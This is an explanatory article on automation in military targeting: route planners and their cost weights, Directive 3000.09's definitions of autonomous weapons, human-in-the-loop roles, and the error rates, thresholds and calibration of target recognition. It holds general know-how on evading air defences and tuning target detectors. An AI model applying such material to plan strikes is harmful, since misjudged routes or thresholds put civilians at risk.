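# Independent decisions in military AI: choosing routes, recommending targets and engaging them

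## Three decisions on the way to a strike

Armed forces now leave to machines some part of three decisions that people used to make. The first is the route an aircraft or missile will take to its target, which a program called a route planner works out by searching for the path that best meets set criteria. The second is the recommendation, a system's report to a person that an object, place or individual may be a target. The third is the engagement, the use of force against a particular target, such as firing at it or flying into it.

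Militaries have used decision-support systems (software that gives people information, options or recommendations but does not itself apply force) since the 1970s, and weapons that pick their own targets have also existed for decades, as Wood, Robbins and colleagues point out in *Stop Saying "AI"* (2026). The early decision-support systems followed rules that experts wrote by hand. Developers now train many newer systems on large amounts of data, so the software can process video, radio traffic and other material too varied for such rules.

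How much of each decision does the machine make, and how much did people settle beforehand? If the machine makes a large part of the decision, is it still a tool that carries out its user's choice, or is it an agent that chooses among actions to reach a goal?

### From finding a target to assessing the strike

Planners know about some targets early enough to schedule them. For targets that turn up during operations, the U.S. Air Force's *Air Force Doctrine Publication 3-60, Targeting* (November 2021) sets out six steps, which the military calls the "kill chain".

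| Step | What happens | Which decision falls here |
|---|---|---|
| Find | Sensors search areas that commanders have given priority and detect something that may be a target. | The recommendation starts here, when someone nominates the object for a closer look. |
| Fix | Sensors confirm what the object is and where it is. Staff estimate how long it will remain open to attack. | The recommendation becomes firm enough to act on. |
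| Track | Sensors keep the object in view. If they lose it, the work goes back to "fix" or even to "find". | None of the three. |
| Target | Staff choose the effect they want and a weapon to produce it, check the legal and other restrictions, estimate the likely harm to civilians, and obtain approval. | The engagement: a person with authority approves it. |
| Engage | Staff confirm that the target is hostile and send the order to the weapon's operator. | The engagement: the operator carries it out. |
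| Assess | Sensors gather evidence of what the strike did. | A recommendation to attack again may follow. |

Choosing a route is not a separate step. An aircraft has to reach the search area before anyone can find a target, and a weapon has to reach the target before it can engage. The Air Force mentions routes mainly as preparation, such as the entry points and paths that planners set in advance for cruise missiles.

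The steps often overlap. When an armed drone detects the target itself, "find" and "fix" can happen almost together, and "target" and "engage" may go ahead without a lengthy approval process. Staffs take such shortcuts because a fleeting target may leave them only minutes for the whole sequence, and the "target" step, with all its checks, can be the longest. American doctrine has also changed since 2021. *USA : le Pentagone révise sa doctrine de ciblage militaire* (Amoussou, 2026) reports that the Pentagon approved a new version in April 2026 that opens the way to more use of AI in designating targets.

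### One mission, handed over piece by piece

Suppose a mobile rocket launcher is hidden in a wooded valley, and an air force wants to destroy it with a remotely piloted aircraft carrying a camera and a missile. In a fully manual strike, a planner studies a map of known air defences and draws a route around them, and a pilot flies it. An analyst watches the video, notices a long vehicle under some trees, compares it with photographs of the launcher and reports it. The commander asks for a second look, consults a lawyer, considers the nearby farmhouse and approves the strike. The pilot fires the missile and guides it to the target. Afterwards, the analyst examines the wreck.

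When software chooses the route, the planner enters a destination, marks the areas to avoid and sets how much extra fuel a safer path is worth. The software returns a path and an autopilot flies it. People still define what counts as a good route, and someone can reject the one the software proposes. Automating the route does not change who chooses the target, although the path does determine which ground the camera passes over.

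Next, software recommends targets. It scans the video and draws a box around anything whose resemblance to a launcher scores above a set value, the confidence threshold. The analyst judges only the boxes instead of watching hours of empty forest. This saves a lot of time, but it also changes what the analyst sees, because a launcher that scores too low never gets a box and a timber lorry that scores high enough arrives already labelled. Software that ranks targets also influences which ones a user sees and concentrates on, according to *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting* (Blanchard and Bruun, 2025), a comparison from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI).

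A commander can delegate more or less of the engagement to the machine. The commander may choose a particular launcher and let the missile steer itself onto it after release. Engineers call automatic steering in the last part of a weapon's flight terminal guidance. The commander may instead specify only a type of target, an area and a period of time, and the aircraft attacks whatever it finds there that matches. Nobody approves the particular vehicle, but people have still set those limits and decided to launch, and someone may be watching with the power to call off the attack. Blanchard and Bruun describe weapons of this kind as applying general decisions that people made in advance to a particular object during the attack. The commander therefore has to judge before the launch what the valley will contain when the aircraft gets there.

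### What counts as an autonomous weapon

The main dividing line in American policy runs between those two ways of handing over the engagement. It comes from the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), better known as Directive 3000.09, which a White House memorandum of 2026 ordered the department to review and update. The directive defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, after activation, "can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". A semi-autonomous weapon system is one intended, once activated, to engage only individual targets or specific target groups that an operator has selected. The first definition is based on what the weapon can do and the second on what people intend it to do, which matters for machines capable of more than their users allow.

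Whether a weapon is semi-autonomous or autonomous depends largely on what counts as a "specific target group". A particular formation of enemy tanks counts, but a model of tank or a general class of targets does not. The weapon in the example is semi-autonomous if the commander sends the aircraft after three launchers that a reconnaissance flight photographed that morning, and autonomous if the commander sends it to attack any launcher of that type.

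Other cases are harder to classify. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026) describes a hypothetical brigade that sends a swarm of drones against a tank formation seen 20 minutes earlier. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered to look for cover. The definitions leave open whether the swarm may now hunt for them one by one, as members of a group that an operator selected.

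The department also counts as semi-autonomous some "fire and forget" missiles that lock on to a target only after launch. Crews must follow procedures that maximize the likelihood that only the selected targets will be in the seeker's view when it switches on. The classification therefore depends on what the crew knows about the area and when it fires, and the same missile launched carelessly into a crowded area might not qualify.

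The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) explains that the definitions depend on the operator's role in selecting and engaging targets and have little to do with technical sophistication. An old and fairly simple weapon can therefore fall into the highest category. The Israeli Harpy, a drone from the early 1990s that detects and destroys radar emitters, is arguably autonomous by the American definition, according to Just Security. Nor does a weapon need AI to count as autonomous. Some writers include landmines, though the directive excludes mines from its scope.

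A second set of terms describes the same differences by the person's role. A human "in the loop" must approve each engagement, while a human "on the loop" can stop a system that otherwise acts on its own. The Congressional Research Service uses "human in the loop" for semi-autonomous weapons and "human on the loop" for what the directive calls operator-supervised autonomous weapons, which let an operator end an engagement before the damage becomes unacceptable. It uses "human out of the loop" for autonomous weapons without such supervision.

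The match is only approximate. An operator who selects a whole formation of tanks does not necessarily approve each shot, yet the weapon still counts as semi-autonomous. The directive treats supervised weapons as a subclass of autonomous weapons, so a system with a human on the loop still counts as autonomous. How much control the supervisor has also depends on how much time there is to intervene.

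### Autonomy belongs to a function

Describing a whole drone as autonomous is misleading, because a person may still control some of its functions. Under the directive, a semi-autonomous weapon may find, track and identify potential targets by itself, point them out to the operator, put selected targets in order of priority, time its fire and home in. Even with nearly every function automatic, the weapon remains semi-autonomous as long as an operator keeps control of the decision to select targets for engagement.

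A drone can thus navigate alone for hours but still need a person's approval to strike. Conversely, operators flew earlier versions of the Switchblade 600 for most of the flight and gave up control only at the final dive. The Switchblade 600 is a loitering munition, a weapon that can wait or search over an area before it strikes. Wood and colleagues apply the same analysis to the uncrewed jets being developed as "wingmen" for human pilots. Navigation, fuel use, target identification, selection, engagement and damage assessment are separate tasks on such an aircraft, and designers may use AI for some but not others.

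Whether a person or the machine decides to engage a target depends as much on settings and orders as on hardware. The American Patriot air-defence system has a manual mode, in which the system detects and selects a target and the operator engages it, and an "auto-fire" mode, in which the system engages by itself. Blanchard and Bruun use it as their example of a system whose category depends on its configuration. With the Altius, a drone from the American company Anduril, the restriction on engaging by itself appears to lie in operating practice as well as in design. The drone can run an entire mission by itself, and Anduril has marketed it as having an operator on the loop. But Just Security cites a 2023 interview with the company's chief executive, according to which the operator must make the final call on whether to engage, which puts the operator in the loop. A description of what a drone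 can do is therefore poor evidence of what it decided in a given strike.

The directive covers only some of the steps between launch and strike. It does not apply to unarmed platforms or to systems that are not weapons. It therefore does not cover software that plans a reconnaissance flight or draws up a list of targets for staff to consider, no matter how much of that work the software does.

### Direct and indirect harm

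Suppose the vehicle under the trees is the timber lorry. An autonomous weapon that mistakes it for a launcher will attack it unless something intervenes. If a decision-support system makes the same mistake, it draws a box around the lorry on a screen, and the driver is harmed only if a person accepts the identification and acts on it. Blanchard and Bruun call the first risk direct and the second indirect, and base much of their comparison on this difference.

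Autonomous weapons and decision-support systems call for different precautions. For autonomous weapons, some measures limit the target types, duration and area before the mission starts, and others give a supervisor a way to stop the weapon. For decision support, the most important precaution is that users can challenge, correct or disregard what the system shows them. Errors other than false matches also matter. A system that fails to show civilians near a real launcher can lead a commander to approve a strike that better information would have ruled out.

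An indirect risk can still be large. Autonomous weapons act only during a mission, whereas decision-support systems can help draw up target lists beforehand, support the mission itself and assess the damage afterwards. A single fault in a system that nominates targets could affect many strikes. The safeguard is the user's scrutiny, but Blanchard and Bruun warn that users may come to approve recommendations passively, partly through automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output despite evidence that should cast doubt on it. If that happens, the lorry driver is hardly safer than with an autonomous weapon.

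Route planners don't fit this scheme well, because a bad route can do damage without any mistake about a target. Wood and colleagues mention software that plans flights for groups of aircraft flying close together, where a bad plan could endanger civilian aircraft and people on the ground.

### Why "military AI" is too broad a term

Public argument often runs all these systems together under one name. Wood and colleagues want to drop the name as far as possible, and they support the case with a loose classification of what militaries use or may soon use:

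- Decision support includes software that processes intelligence and software that nominates targets.
- Autonomous targeting and engagement runs from "last mile" systems, which take over only near the target or after losing contact with the operator, to aircraft that plan and fly a whole mission, and to swarms.
- Process optimisation takes in predictive maintenance, mission support such as aerial refuelling, and the development of new tactics through simulated war games.
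- Military bureaucracy has its own programs, for searching regulations, answering emails and writing reports.

They argue that a criticism of one type of system does not always apply to another. Face recognition may work worse for some ethnic groups. A program that transcribes and summarises intercepted radio speech is more likely to have trouble with a local dialect in which harmless expressions sound suspicious. Maintenance software learns least about the worst failures, because the data may be lost with the aircraft. These objections are of little help in deciding whether a missile should choose its own target.

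The worries also differ within targeting. Wood and colleagues think the special danger of target nomination is that people will offload a grave moral and legal decision onto software, while for last-mile weapons they worry mostly about reliability and mistaken targets. Their view of last-mile weapons is easier to accept when the operator has tightly limited the area and the target than when the weapon searches widely, and they include those tight limits in their description of such weapons.

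Some criticisms do apply to AI in both weapons and decision support. The shared weaknesses that Blanchard and Bruun list include opaque reasoning, dependence on good data, exposure to deliberate deception, and failure in environments the designers did not anticipate. These are still best assessed for a particular system doing a particular task. In the classification, recommendations fall under decision support and engagements under autonomous targeting, but route planning appears in more than one category, as a service to refuelling aircraft and as one of many functions in a jet that flies its whole mission alone.

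## Choosing a route to the target

A route planner works from a map of the terrain, the aircraft's fuel and turning limits, the positions of known air defences and any zones the aircraft must not enter. It searches for the path with the lowest penalty score and returns it as a list of waypoints, usually with altitudes and speeds.

Staff officers planned routes from much the same information long before software took over the job. An account from the Federation of American Scientists (FAS) describes how they planned early missions for the Tomahawk, a cruise missile launched from American ships and submarines. The route had to be within the missile's range, avoid steep mountains and concentrations of air defences, and pass over ground the missile could navigate by. When such requirements conflict, a person can use judgement, but software needs numbers to weigh one against another.

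### The price of danger

A simple planner charges each route its length plus the danger along it, multiplied by a weight:

cost = length + w × H

H is the danger per kilometre, added up over the whole path. If the danger under a certain radar is 0.02 per kilometre, the defences have roughly a 2% chance of shooting the aircraft down in each kilometre there, and ten such kilometres add 0.2 to H. The chance of surviving the whole flight is exp(−H), because the chances of surviving successive stretches multiply, and multiplying exponentials means adding their exponents. A computer can therefore add up danger leg by leg, as it does distance. The weight w is the number of extra kilometres worth flying to avoid one unit of H.

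Suppose there are two routes to a target. The direct one is 100 km long, with 40 km under radar, so H is 0.8 and the aircraft has a 45% chance of surviving. The detour is 130 km long, with only 10 km under radar, so H is 0.2 and the chance of surviving is 82%. The direct route's score is 100 + 0.8w and the detour's is 130 + 0.2w, and the planner picks the route with the lower score. The scores are equal at w = 50, so the planner picks the direct route if w is below 50 and the detour if it is above.

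If 12 km of the detour crosses a town, the result stays the same, because the formula has no term for towns. Suppose someone adds a penalty of u for every kilometre over the town. At w = 100, the direct route's total is then 180 and the detour's is 150 + 12u, so the choice switches back to the direct route when u exceeds 2.5.

| Weight on danger (w) | Charge per km over the town (u) | Cost of direct route | Cost of detour | Result |
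|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0 | 116 | 134 | Direct |
| 50 | 0 | 140 | 140 | Tie |
| 100 | 0 | 180 | 150 | Detour |
| 100 | 2.5 | 180 | 180 | Tie |
| 100 | 4 | 180 | 198 | Direct |

The radar, the town and the aircraft are the same in every row, so which route is "optimal" depends on weights that people chose. A harm they leave out of the formula has no effect on the choice of route. The estimate of danger matters just as much. If the true danger under the radar is 0.01 per kilometre, w has to reach 100 before the detour becomes the optimal route.

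Some planners use a limit instead of a weight. Zabarankin, Uryasev and Murphey (2006), in *Aircraft routing under the risk of detection*, look for the least risky path within a maximum length. In the example, a maximum of 120 km forces the direct route and 130 km allows the detour, so somebody still has to decide how much extra distance to accept for a safer route. Their model also lets the risk depend on the aircraft's heading, since an aircraft reflects radar more strongly from some angles than from others.

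Such formulas can easily leave out the people on the ground. Fu and Yang (2026), in *Intent-Context Synergy Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous UAV Decision-Making in Air Combat*, plan routes for a reconnaissance drone that has to reach an area without hostile drones detecting it, and they score each route on path length and threat. The omission does no harm in their simulation, which has no inhabitants. Over a real country, the same formula would rate a route over a town no worse than a route of equal length and threat over a desert.

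Civilian planners show that the missing term isn't hard to write. In *Evolutionary Biparty Multiobjective UAV Path Planning*, Chen, Luo and colleagues (2026) calculate the risk to pedestrians under a city drone by multiplying the chance of a crash, the area it would affect, the population density there and the chance that the impact kills. They add risks to vehicles and property, and noise. They also object to letting one decision-maker trade all of this against efficiency. One of their illustrative routes scores 3 and 1 on two efficiency measures and 3 and 3 on two safety measures, where lower is better. Another scores 2 on all four. An ordinary optimiser keeps the first route because of the 1, but a safety department would reject it because the second is better on both safety measures. Their method therefore favours routes that are good from each department's point of view.

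### How A* searches the map

A person can compare two routes by hand, but a real map offers far too many to price one at a time. The classic way round this is A* (pronounced "A-star"), which Hart, Nilsson and Raphael (1968) published in *A Formal Basis for the Heuristic Determination of Minimum Cost Paths*. A* treats the map as a network of points, with a cost for moving from each point to its neighbours. Every point it reaches gets a score, f = g + h. Here g is the cost of the cheapest path found so far from the start to that point, and h is an estimate of the cost still to come. The search then runs as follows:

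1. Put the starting point on a list of open points and work out its score.
2. Take the open point with the lowest score.
3. If that point is the destination, stop and trace the path back to the start.
4. Otherwise close the point, score its neighbours and add them to the list. If the search has reached a neighbour before, keep whichever path to it is cheaper. Return to step 2.

Hart and his co-authors suggest using the straight-line distance for h when searching for the shortest road between two cities, because no road can be shorter. The same estimate works for the cost formula above, since the danger and population terms can only add to the distance.

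Take the two routes again with w = 100 and no charge for the town, so that a kilometre under radar costs 3 and any other kilometre costs 1. Suppose the radar covers the direct route from kilometre 30 to kilometre 70. The detour consists of two straight legs of 65 km, with radar cover from kilometre 80 to kilometre 90. With only a handful of points on the map, A* takes them in this order after the start:

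| Point | Cost so far (g) | Straight line to the destination (h) | Score (f) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct route, edge of the radar cover | 30 | 70 | 100 |
| Direct route, 10 km into the cover | 60 | 60 | 120 |
| Detour, halfway | 65 | 65 | 130 |
| Direct route, 20 km into the cover | 90 | 50 | 140 |
| Detour, just past the cover | 110 | 40 | 150 |
| Destination, by the detour | 150 | 0 | 150 |

The search stops there. The next point on the direct route, 30 km into the cover, has a score of 160, and A* doesn't need to search beyond it.

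As long as h never overestimates, the search cannot stop with a route that costs more than the lowest-cost one. If it were about to, some point on the lowest-cost route would still be on the open list with the right value of g. That point's score could not exceed the cost of the lowest-cost route, so step 2 would have taken it first. Setting h to zero everywhere keeps the guarantee, but the search then spreads in all directions and takes longer. In either case, the proof covers only the network and the costs that someone gave the planner.

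### Random samples instead of a grid

Networks grow very quickly when a planner also has to consider altitude, heading and speed. A hundred possible values for each of five quantities makes ten billion points. Sampling planners try points at random instead of laying out the whole network. One of the best known, the rapidly-exploring random tree (RRT), grows a tree of flyable paths from the start. It draws a random point, finds the nearest branch and extends that branch a short way towards the point if nothing is in the way.

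RRT often finds a route quickly, but the route may not be a good one. In *Sampling-based Algorithms for Optimal Motion Planning*, Karaman and Frazzoli (2011) proved that, under mild conditions, the quality of the routes from widely used sampling planners converges to a value below the optimum, however long the planners run. The basic RRT never revises its old connections. Their version, RRT*, attaches each new point to whichever nearby branch gives the best path from the start. It then checks whether the path to any neighbouring point would be better through the new one, and reconnects that point if so. With these two additions, route quality converges to the optimum with probability one as the number of samples grows.

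Robot builders have since adopted planners of this kind for a number of systems, according to the review *Asymptotically Optimal Sampling-Based Motion Planning Methods* (2020). But the guarantee holds only with an unlimited number of samples, so an aircraft that needs a route within two seconds gets the best one found in that time.

Designers also combine methods. *Cooperative Multi-Agent Path Planning for Heterogeneous UAVs in Contested Environments* (Stagg and Peterson, 2025) first runs A* on a coarse network of lines that pass between radars, closer to the weaker ones. A second program then turns that route into a curve the aircraft can fly.

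### Changing the route in flight

If the map changes after take-off, the simplest fix is to rerun the search from the aircraft's current position. Some versions of A* save time by keeping the costs from the previous search and correcting only those the change affects.

*Adaptive Long-range UAV Flight Planning using Monte Carlo Search Trees* (2026) tests a different kind of planner, which tries many sequences of moves and spends most of its computing time on the promising ones. In one simulated flight, the drone takes off with a plan that doesn't account for a storm. When a storm alert arrives, the onboard planner searches again and produces a diversion. It has until the aircraft reaches its next waypoint to do this.

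The planner in that test responds to changes in the map. *MOAR Planner* (2026) describes a design for a drone that inspects infrastructure such as power lines. Its software compares routes by safety, time and energy, and during the flight it also adjusts the weight on each according to risk factors. In the two-route example, this would be like the software raising w from 40 to 60 in mid-flight and turning onto the detour. People wrote the rule for changing the weight, but nobody chose the value 60 or could have looked at the final route before take-off.

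Planners can also learn through reinforcement learning, in which software tries out manoeuvres in a simulation and adjusts itself to collect more reward. The cost formula is used during training, to set the rewards. Fu and Yang trained their reconnaissance drone this way. One part of the system predicts the movements of hostile drones from their past tracks. Three separately trained parts handle safe cruising, stealth and breaking through, and control passes to the part whose best move scores furthest above the alternatives. The system succeeded in 88% of its simulated missions and was exposed to the enemy an average of 0.24 times per mission. It beat the older methods Fu and Yang compared it with, but the simulation kept the drone at a fixed altitude. Learned planners like this one also lack the kind of proof that A* has.

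A hybrid approach keeps more of the reasoning explicit. In *Integrating Symbolic RL Planning into a BDI-based Autonomous UAV Framework* (2025), engineers define the drone's possible actions and their rules in a formal language, and a neural network learns to choose among them on small problems before moving to larger ones. The test compares this system with a drone that flies a standard search pattern and makes a simple avoidance move when it meets a threat. Success is measured by distance flown, so the designers' choice of measure again determines what counts as better.

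### From fixed routes to missiles that adjust their own

The 288 Tomahawks that the United States fired at Iraq in 1991 followed routes that planners ashore had prepared in advance. The missiles did not search for their targets. Froggett (1992), a retired Navy commander who had helped manage the programme, pointed out that a Tomahawk "flies to a point in space and blows up" and that nobody could recall one in flight.

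The missile's navigation method limited its routes. It measured the rise and fall of the ground beneath it and compared the profile with a stored elevation map, a method that hardly works over flat desert. The retired general Bernard Trainor told PBS that the Navy therefore used routes it had programmed long before the crisis, over the Zagros Mountains in Iran.

Having so few routes was dangerous. GAO's *Cruise Missiles* (1995), a report from the audit office of the U.S. Congress, found that the repeated use of a few routes had alerted Iraqi defences. According to Norman Friedman's history of the war, which PBS quotes, between two and six Tomahawks were shot down. Most or all of them were lost in a single hastily arranged attack, in which the missiles had to follow the same path most of the way. A planner that gives each kilometre a fixed level of danger would miss this, because the danger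 rises as gunners see more missiles fly the same route.

The Navy then added satellite guidance, which allowed routes away from the mapped strips of ground. GAO reported that the upgrades also cut planning time by about 90% and let planners coordinate arrival times much more accurately. The missile began to adjust its own path in Bosnia on 10 September 1995, when onboard software gave each Tomahawk a small offset from its planned route so that the missiles would not interfere with one another. Pollack, Ferguson and Chrysostomou judge in *Tomahawk Deconfliction* that some missiles would probably have missed their targets without the software. This is the developers' own estimate, since their laboratory had directed the work.

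*Automation in Military Operations* (2022), a briefing for the British Parliament by the Parliamentary Office of Science and Technology, reports that armed forces were already using missiles that could change their path in flight to reach a target without human input. It is harder to establish how well such missiles work, and the Tomahawk's history is a reason for caution. Froggett wrote soon after the Gulf War that about 85% of the Tomahawks had hit their targets. In 1997, GAO's *Operation Desert Storm* concluded that many postwar claims by manufacturers and the Defense Department about weapons including the Tomahawk were "overstated, misleading, inconsistent with the data, or unverifiable".

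### Navigating without satellite signals

Satellite guidance freed routes from the mapped strips, but its signals are so faint when they reach an aircraft that a jammer on the ground can drown them out and a more elaborate transmitter can imitate them. An aircraft without usable signals falls back on inertial navigation, which measures acceleration and turning to work out its movement since the last known position. Small errors accumulate, so after a while the aircraft needs a position fix from an outside source.

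Software can use an aircraft's camera to follow features on the ground from one frame to the next and work out how far the aircraft has moved. This slows the build-up of error in its estimated position but does not stop it. The software can also match the camera's view against a stored picture of a known place, which gives the aircraft's position directly.

In 1991 the Tomahawk already used the second method near the end of its flight. Froggett put the typical error at less than 18 metres, most of it from the reference map, and described how planners reduced it by measuring the target's position relative to the scene in the picture. If the view did not match the picture well enough, the missile got no update and could lose accuracy. Planners therefore chose scenes that stayed the same over time and, where possible, pictures taken in conditions like those of the mission.

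Cameras and computers have improved greatly since then, but picture matching still works only where the ground resembles the stored picture. Snow, flooding or bomb damage can spoil the match, and open water has few features to match. A manufacturer's assurance that a drone can fly without satellite signals is therefore of little use by itself. A buyer would need to know the position error after a given distance, the terrain and weather in the tests, and whether the drone carried a map of the area.

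### How a correct calculation gives a bad route

Air defences move, and a threat map can be out of date by the time an aircraft takes off. Suppose the radar in the example moves overnight and now covers 40 km of the detour. A* works correctly on the old map, so the planner still calculates an 82% chance of survival. The real figure is 45%, and the aircraft flies an extra 30 km for no benefit.

Costley, Droge and colleagues (2022), in *Path Planning with Uncertainty for Aircraft Under Threat of Detection*, criticise path planners for treating the positions of the aircraft and the radar, and the radar's characteristics, as known exactly. Their planner calculates how much each source of error adds to the uncertainty about detection, and adjusts the path to keep the risk of detection below a threshold. The people planning the mission can also use this breakdown to see which unknown would be most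 worth reducing.

Stagg and Peterson make the same complaint about earlier work and propose sending expendable drones ahead to find the radars. The more valuable aircraft then follows a route that allows for any remaining uncertainty about the radars. They have tested this only in simulation, and they assume that the drones can always tell which radar a signal came from.

Unmapped obstacles cause a different kind of failure, because a basic planner treats space that looks empty on the map as free. Even adding a penalty for collisions may not help. Chen and colleagues base theirs on the general distribution of building heights in a city, so it penalizes some altitudes more than others but cannot steer a drone around a particular crane. Onboard sensors may detect the crane, but the aircraft still needs enough room to turn.

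A wrong position estimate can ruin a good plan. If the estimate is off by 500 metres, the aircraft flies 500 metres away from its planned route, perhaps over a village the planner had avoided. An enemy can cause this error deliberately by imitating satellite navigation signals.

### Whether routing is harmless

People choose the destination and how much weight to give each factor. The software calculates a route from those choices, and someone can check it before takeoff, so the process can seem routine.

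But the route also determines which people a missile flies over. The Tomahawks that crossed the Zagros Mountains flew over a country that was not fighting in the war. GAO listed as an advantage of cruise missiles that they can avoid the need for permission to cross a third country's airspace. This helps the attacker but does not obviously benefit the people under the flight path.

The route also determines where a failed weapon comes down. By Friedman's count, six Tomahawks fell into the water soon after launch in 1991, where they were unlikely to hurt anyone. A missile shot down later in its flight falls somewhere along the route the planners chose. Adding a penalty for overflight does not fully solve this problem. In the last row of the cost table, the penalty protects the town by sending the aircraft along the direct route, where the defences are about three times as likely to shoot it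 down. The formula does not account for the risk of wreckage falling on people who live under that route.

The route also affects when the weapon arrives. At 180 km/h the detour adds ten minutes, enough time for a bus to pull up beside the target or for a launcher to drive away. If a commander approved the strike based on what would be there at noon, that approval does not cover a strike at 12:10.

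The view that route planning is harmless is strongest when the planner only proposes a route before take-off and a person can see the town on the map. It is much weaker when the planner changes the route or its own weights in flight. Even before take-off, a reviewer needs more than a single line labelled "optimal". *A Proposal for an Agentic AI Architecture to Support Multi-Domain Decision-Making* (Braga, Barbieri and colleagues, 2026) suggests that software for the Brazilian armed forces should offer alternative routes for transport and troop movements and explain the advantages and risks of each. Recommendations that could affect weapons would need human approval. The design has not yet been built. In the example, it would show the person choosing the route the 45%, the 82% and the 12 km of rooftops.

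## Recognising a target in sensor data

Before a planner can take a launcher's position from a map, someone or something has to establish that the object there is a launcher. Armed forces use target recognition for part of this work, automatically matching sensor data to a class of target, such as a tank or a radar. The same match, with the same chance of error, can lead to a recommendation on an analyst's screen or an attack by an autonomous weapon.

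### From signatures to learned patterns

The simplest method compares a measurement with a stored description. Blanchard and Bruun describe autonomous weapons as working from target profiles and technical indicators that people program in advance. An air-defence radar, for example, has to transmit to work, and a receiver can match the frequency, length and spacing of its pulses against a library of known radars. Software can similarly measure the length of a ship's hull and the position of its masts from its outline, then search a catalogue for the closest fit.

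An engineer can see exactly which measurements produced such a match. But a radar crew can switch off its transmitter, and a ship's outline looks very different from the front than from the side.

Vehicles on land are harder to recognise because they are small and their surroundings are cluttered. Much of the research uses synthetic aperture radar, which builds an image from radar echoes and works at night and through cloud. *Fifty Years of SAR Automatic Target Recognition* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2025) traces the classic three-stage design to a 1993 proposal by Lincoln Laboratory, an American defence research centre. The first stage quickly discards ground that obviously contains no target. The second separates likely targets from false alarms caused by rocks, trees and other clutter, and the third identifies the type of object. Engineers originally hand-picked the features that the third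 stage compared, such as the arrangement of the strongest echoes.

Most newer systems learn the features from examples. People label a large number of images, a neural network predicts a label for each one, and a training procedure adjusts the numbers inside the network to make wrong predictions less likely. After many rounds, the network can produce a score for each class from a new image. Developers don't have to describe what a launcher looks like, which also means they haven't specified which parts of the image should affect the score. Modern War Institute's *MWI Autonomy Papers 2* (2026) notes that such algorithms can search more material than people can, though not necessarily more accurately.

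### Adding a second sensor

A thermal camera can show whether an engine is warm, and a radar can measure how fast a vehicle is moving. Military software also analyses audio and seismic data, according to Wood and colleagues. A system can feed all these data into one network, or process each sensor's data separately and then combine the results.

A second sensor helps only if it measures something relevant that the first one missed. *When appearance and motion disagree* (Reifschneider, 2026) examines uncrewed attack boats disguised as harmless craft. Such a boat can look harmless on camera, and a radar check that only confirms a boat is there doesn't expose the disguise.

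Reifschneider therefore tested whether a boat's movement fits its label, using recorded ship tracks combined with simulated attacks. One check measured how quickly a boat was closing on the protected site. At 15–20 knots, it flagged 94–95% of boats that the camera had labelled recreational and that headed straight for the site from within 4 nautical miles. A check on speed alone flagged 12%. Raising an alarm on either check gave a false-alarm rate of 4.9% overall and 12.3% for recreational traffic.

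### The threshold and the 10,000 vehicles

The system reports a match only when the score passes the confidence threshold. With a lower threshold, it finds more targets but also produces more false matches, mistaking something else for a target.

Suppose 100 of the 10,000 vehicles on a region's roads are launchers. At a loose threshold, the detector finds 95% of the launchers and wrongly flags 5% of the other 9,900 vehicles. At a strict threshold, it finds 80% of the launchers and wrongly flags 0.5% of the other vehicles.

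| | Loose threshold | Strict threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Launchers found | 95 | 80 |
| Launchers missed | 5 | 20 |
| False matches | 495 | about 50 |
| Total reports | 590 | about 130 |
| Share of reports that are launchers | 16% | 62% |

If 1% of the vehicles in a region are launchers, a detector that finds 95% of them and wrongly flags 5% of other vehicles will be wrong in about five out of six of its reports. There are so many other vehicles that even a small error rate among them produces more false reports than correct ones. If only ten of 10,000 vehicles were launchers, the detector would give about 509 reports, of which 2% would be right. If half the vehicles were launchers, 95% would be right. A test on equal numbers of pictures of launchers and lorries can therefore give a very misleading idea of how the detector will perform on a real road.

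Overall accuracy is also a poor guide. Software that never reports a launcher classifies 99% of these vehicles correctly, because 99% of them are not launchers. Software using the loose threshold classifies only 95% correctly.

Somebody has to choose between missing launchers and accepting false matches, and a threshold that makes sense for recommending targets can be indefensible for engaging them. Going from the strict threshold to the loose one finds 15 more launchers and adds about 445 false matches, or roughly 30 for each extra launcher. If each report only prompts an analyst to look at a picture for ten seconds, checking 30 false matches takes five minutes. If a weapon attacks everything above the threshold, it attacks about 30 vehicles with people in them for each extra launcher.

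A second sensor can reduce both missed launchers and false matches. Suppose two sensors each perform as the detector does at the loose threshold, and the system reports a vehicle only when both flag it. If their errors are independent, the system finds about 90 launchers with only 25 false matches, so 78% of its reports are right. These results are better than the strict threshold's on every line of the table. But two cameras may well mistake a long lorry under trees for a launcher for the same reason, and then the second camera adds much less than this calculation suggests.

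### When a score can be trusted

A score of 0.8 means an 80% chance that the object is a launcher only if the detector is calibrated, meaning that about 80% of its detections with that score are correct. *Generalization Under Scrutiny* (2026), a review of detectors in unfamiliar conditions, reports that engineers usually establish calibration on data like the training data, and that it often fails on other data. Scores may then be too high or too low, by amounts that vary with the class and size of the object.

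Calibration can fail even if every vehicle looks the same as before. Suppose engineers calibrated the detector on a collection in which half of the vehicles were launchers. A score of 0.8 there means odds of 4 to 1. The odds before looking were even, so the image multiplied them by 4. In the region with 100 launchers, the odds before looking are 1 to 99, and the same image raises them to 4 to 99, a chance of about 4%.

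The threshold also becomes less reliable in new conditions. *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* (2026), which deals with civilian cars, reviews two methods that set a threshold for each class on familiar data and then use it in changed conditions. Neither method guarantees a particular rate of missed objects in those changed conditions. In one test, recalibration made the scores more trustworthy in fog, but the fog still made the detector worse at locating objects. With trustworthy scores, an operator can at least see when a detection is uncertain.

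### New ground and new angles

A network learns whatever distinguishes the classes in its training images, which may not be the vehicles themselves. Shaya (2026) tested this in *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?* by blanking out the vehicles in MSTAR, a set of radar images of ten military vehicle types that researchers have relied on for more than 25 years. The network identified 99.1% of the vehicles correctly from complete images. It still identified 73.3% correctly when the middle of each image was blacked out and only a thin frame of ground remained, compared with the 10% expected from guessing.

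The ground can reveal which target is present because of how the images were collected. *ATRNet-STAR* (2025), which introduced a newer and much larger collection, describes MSTAR as images of a single flat, grassy scene in which target and background are correlated. The newer collection covers 40 civilian vehicle types in five kinds of scene. Shaya trained networks on the newer collection's two simple scenes, sandstone and bare soil, and tested them on factory, urban and woodland scenes.

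| Part of the image supplied | Accuracy on familiar scenes | Accuracy on new scenes |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 96.8% | 22.8% |
| Background only | 75.6% | 6.9% |
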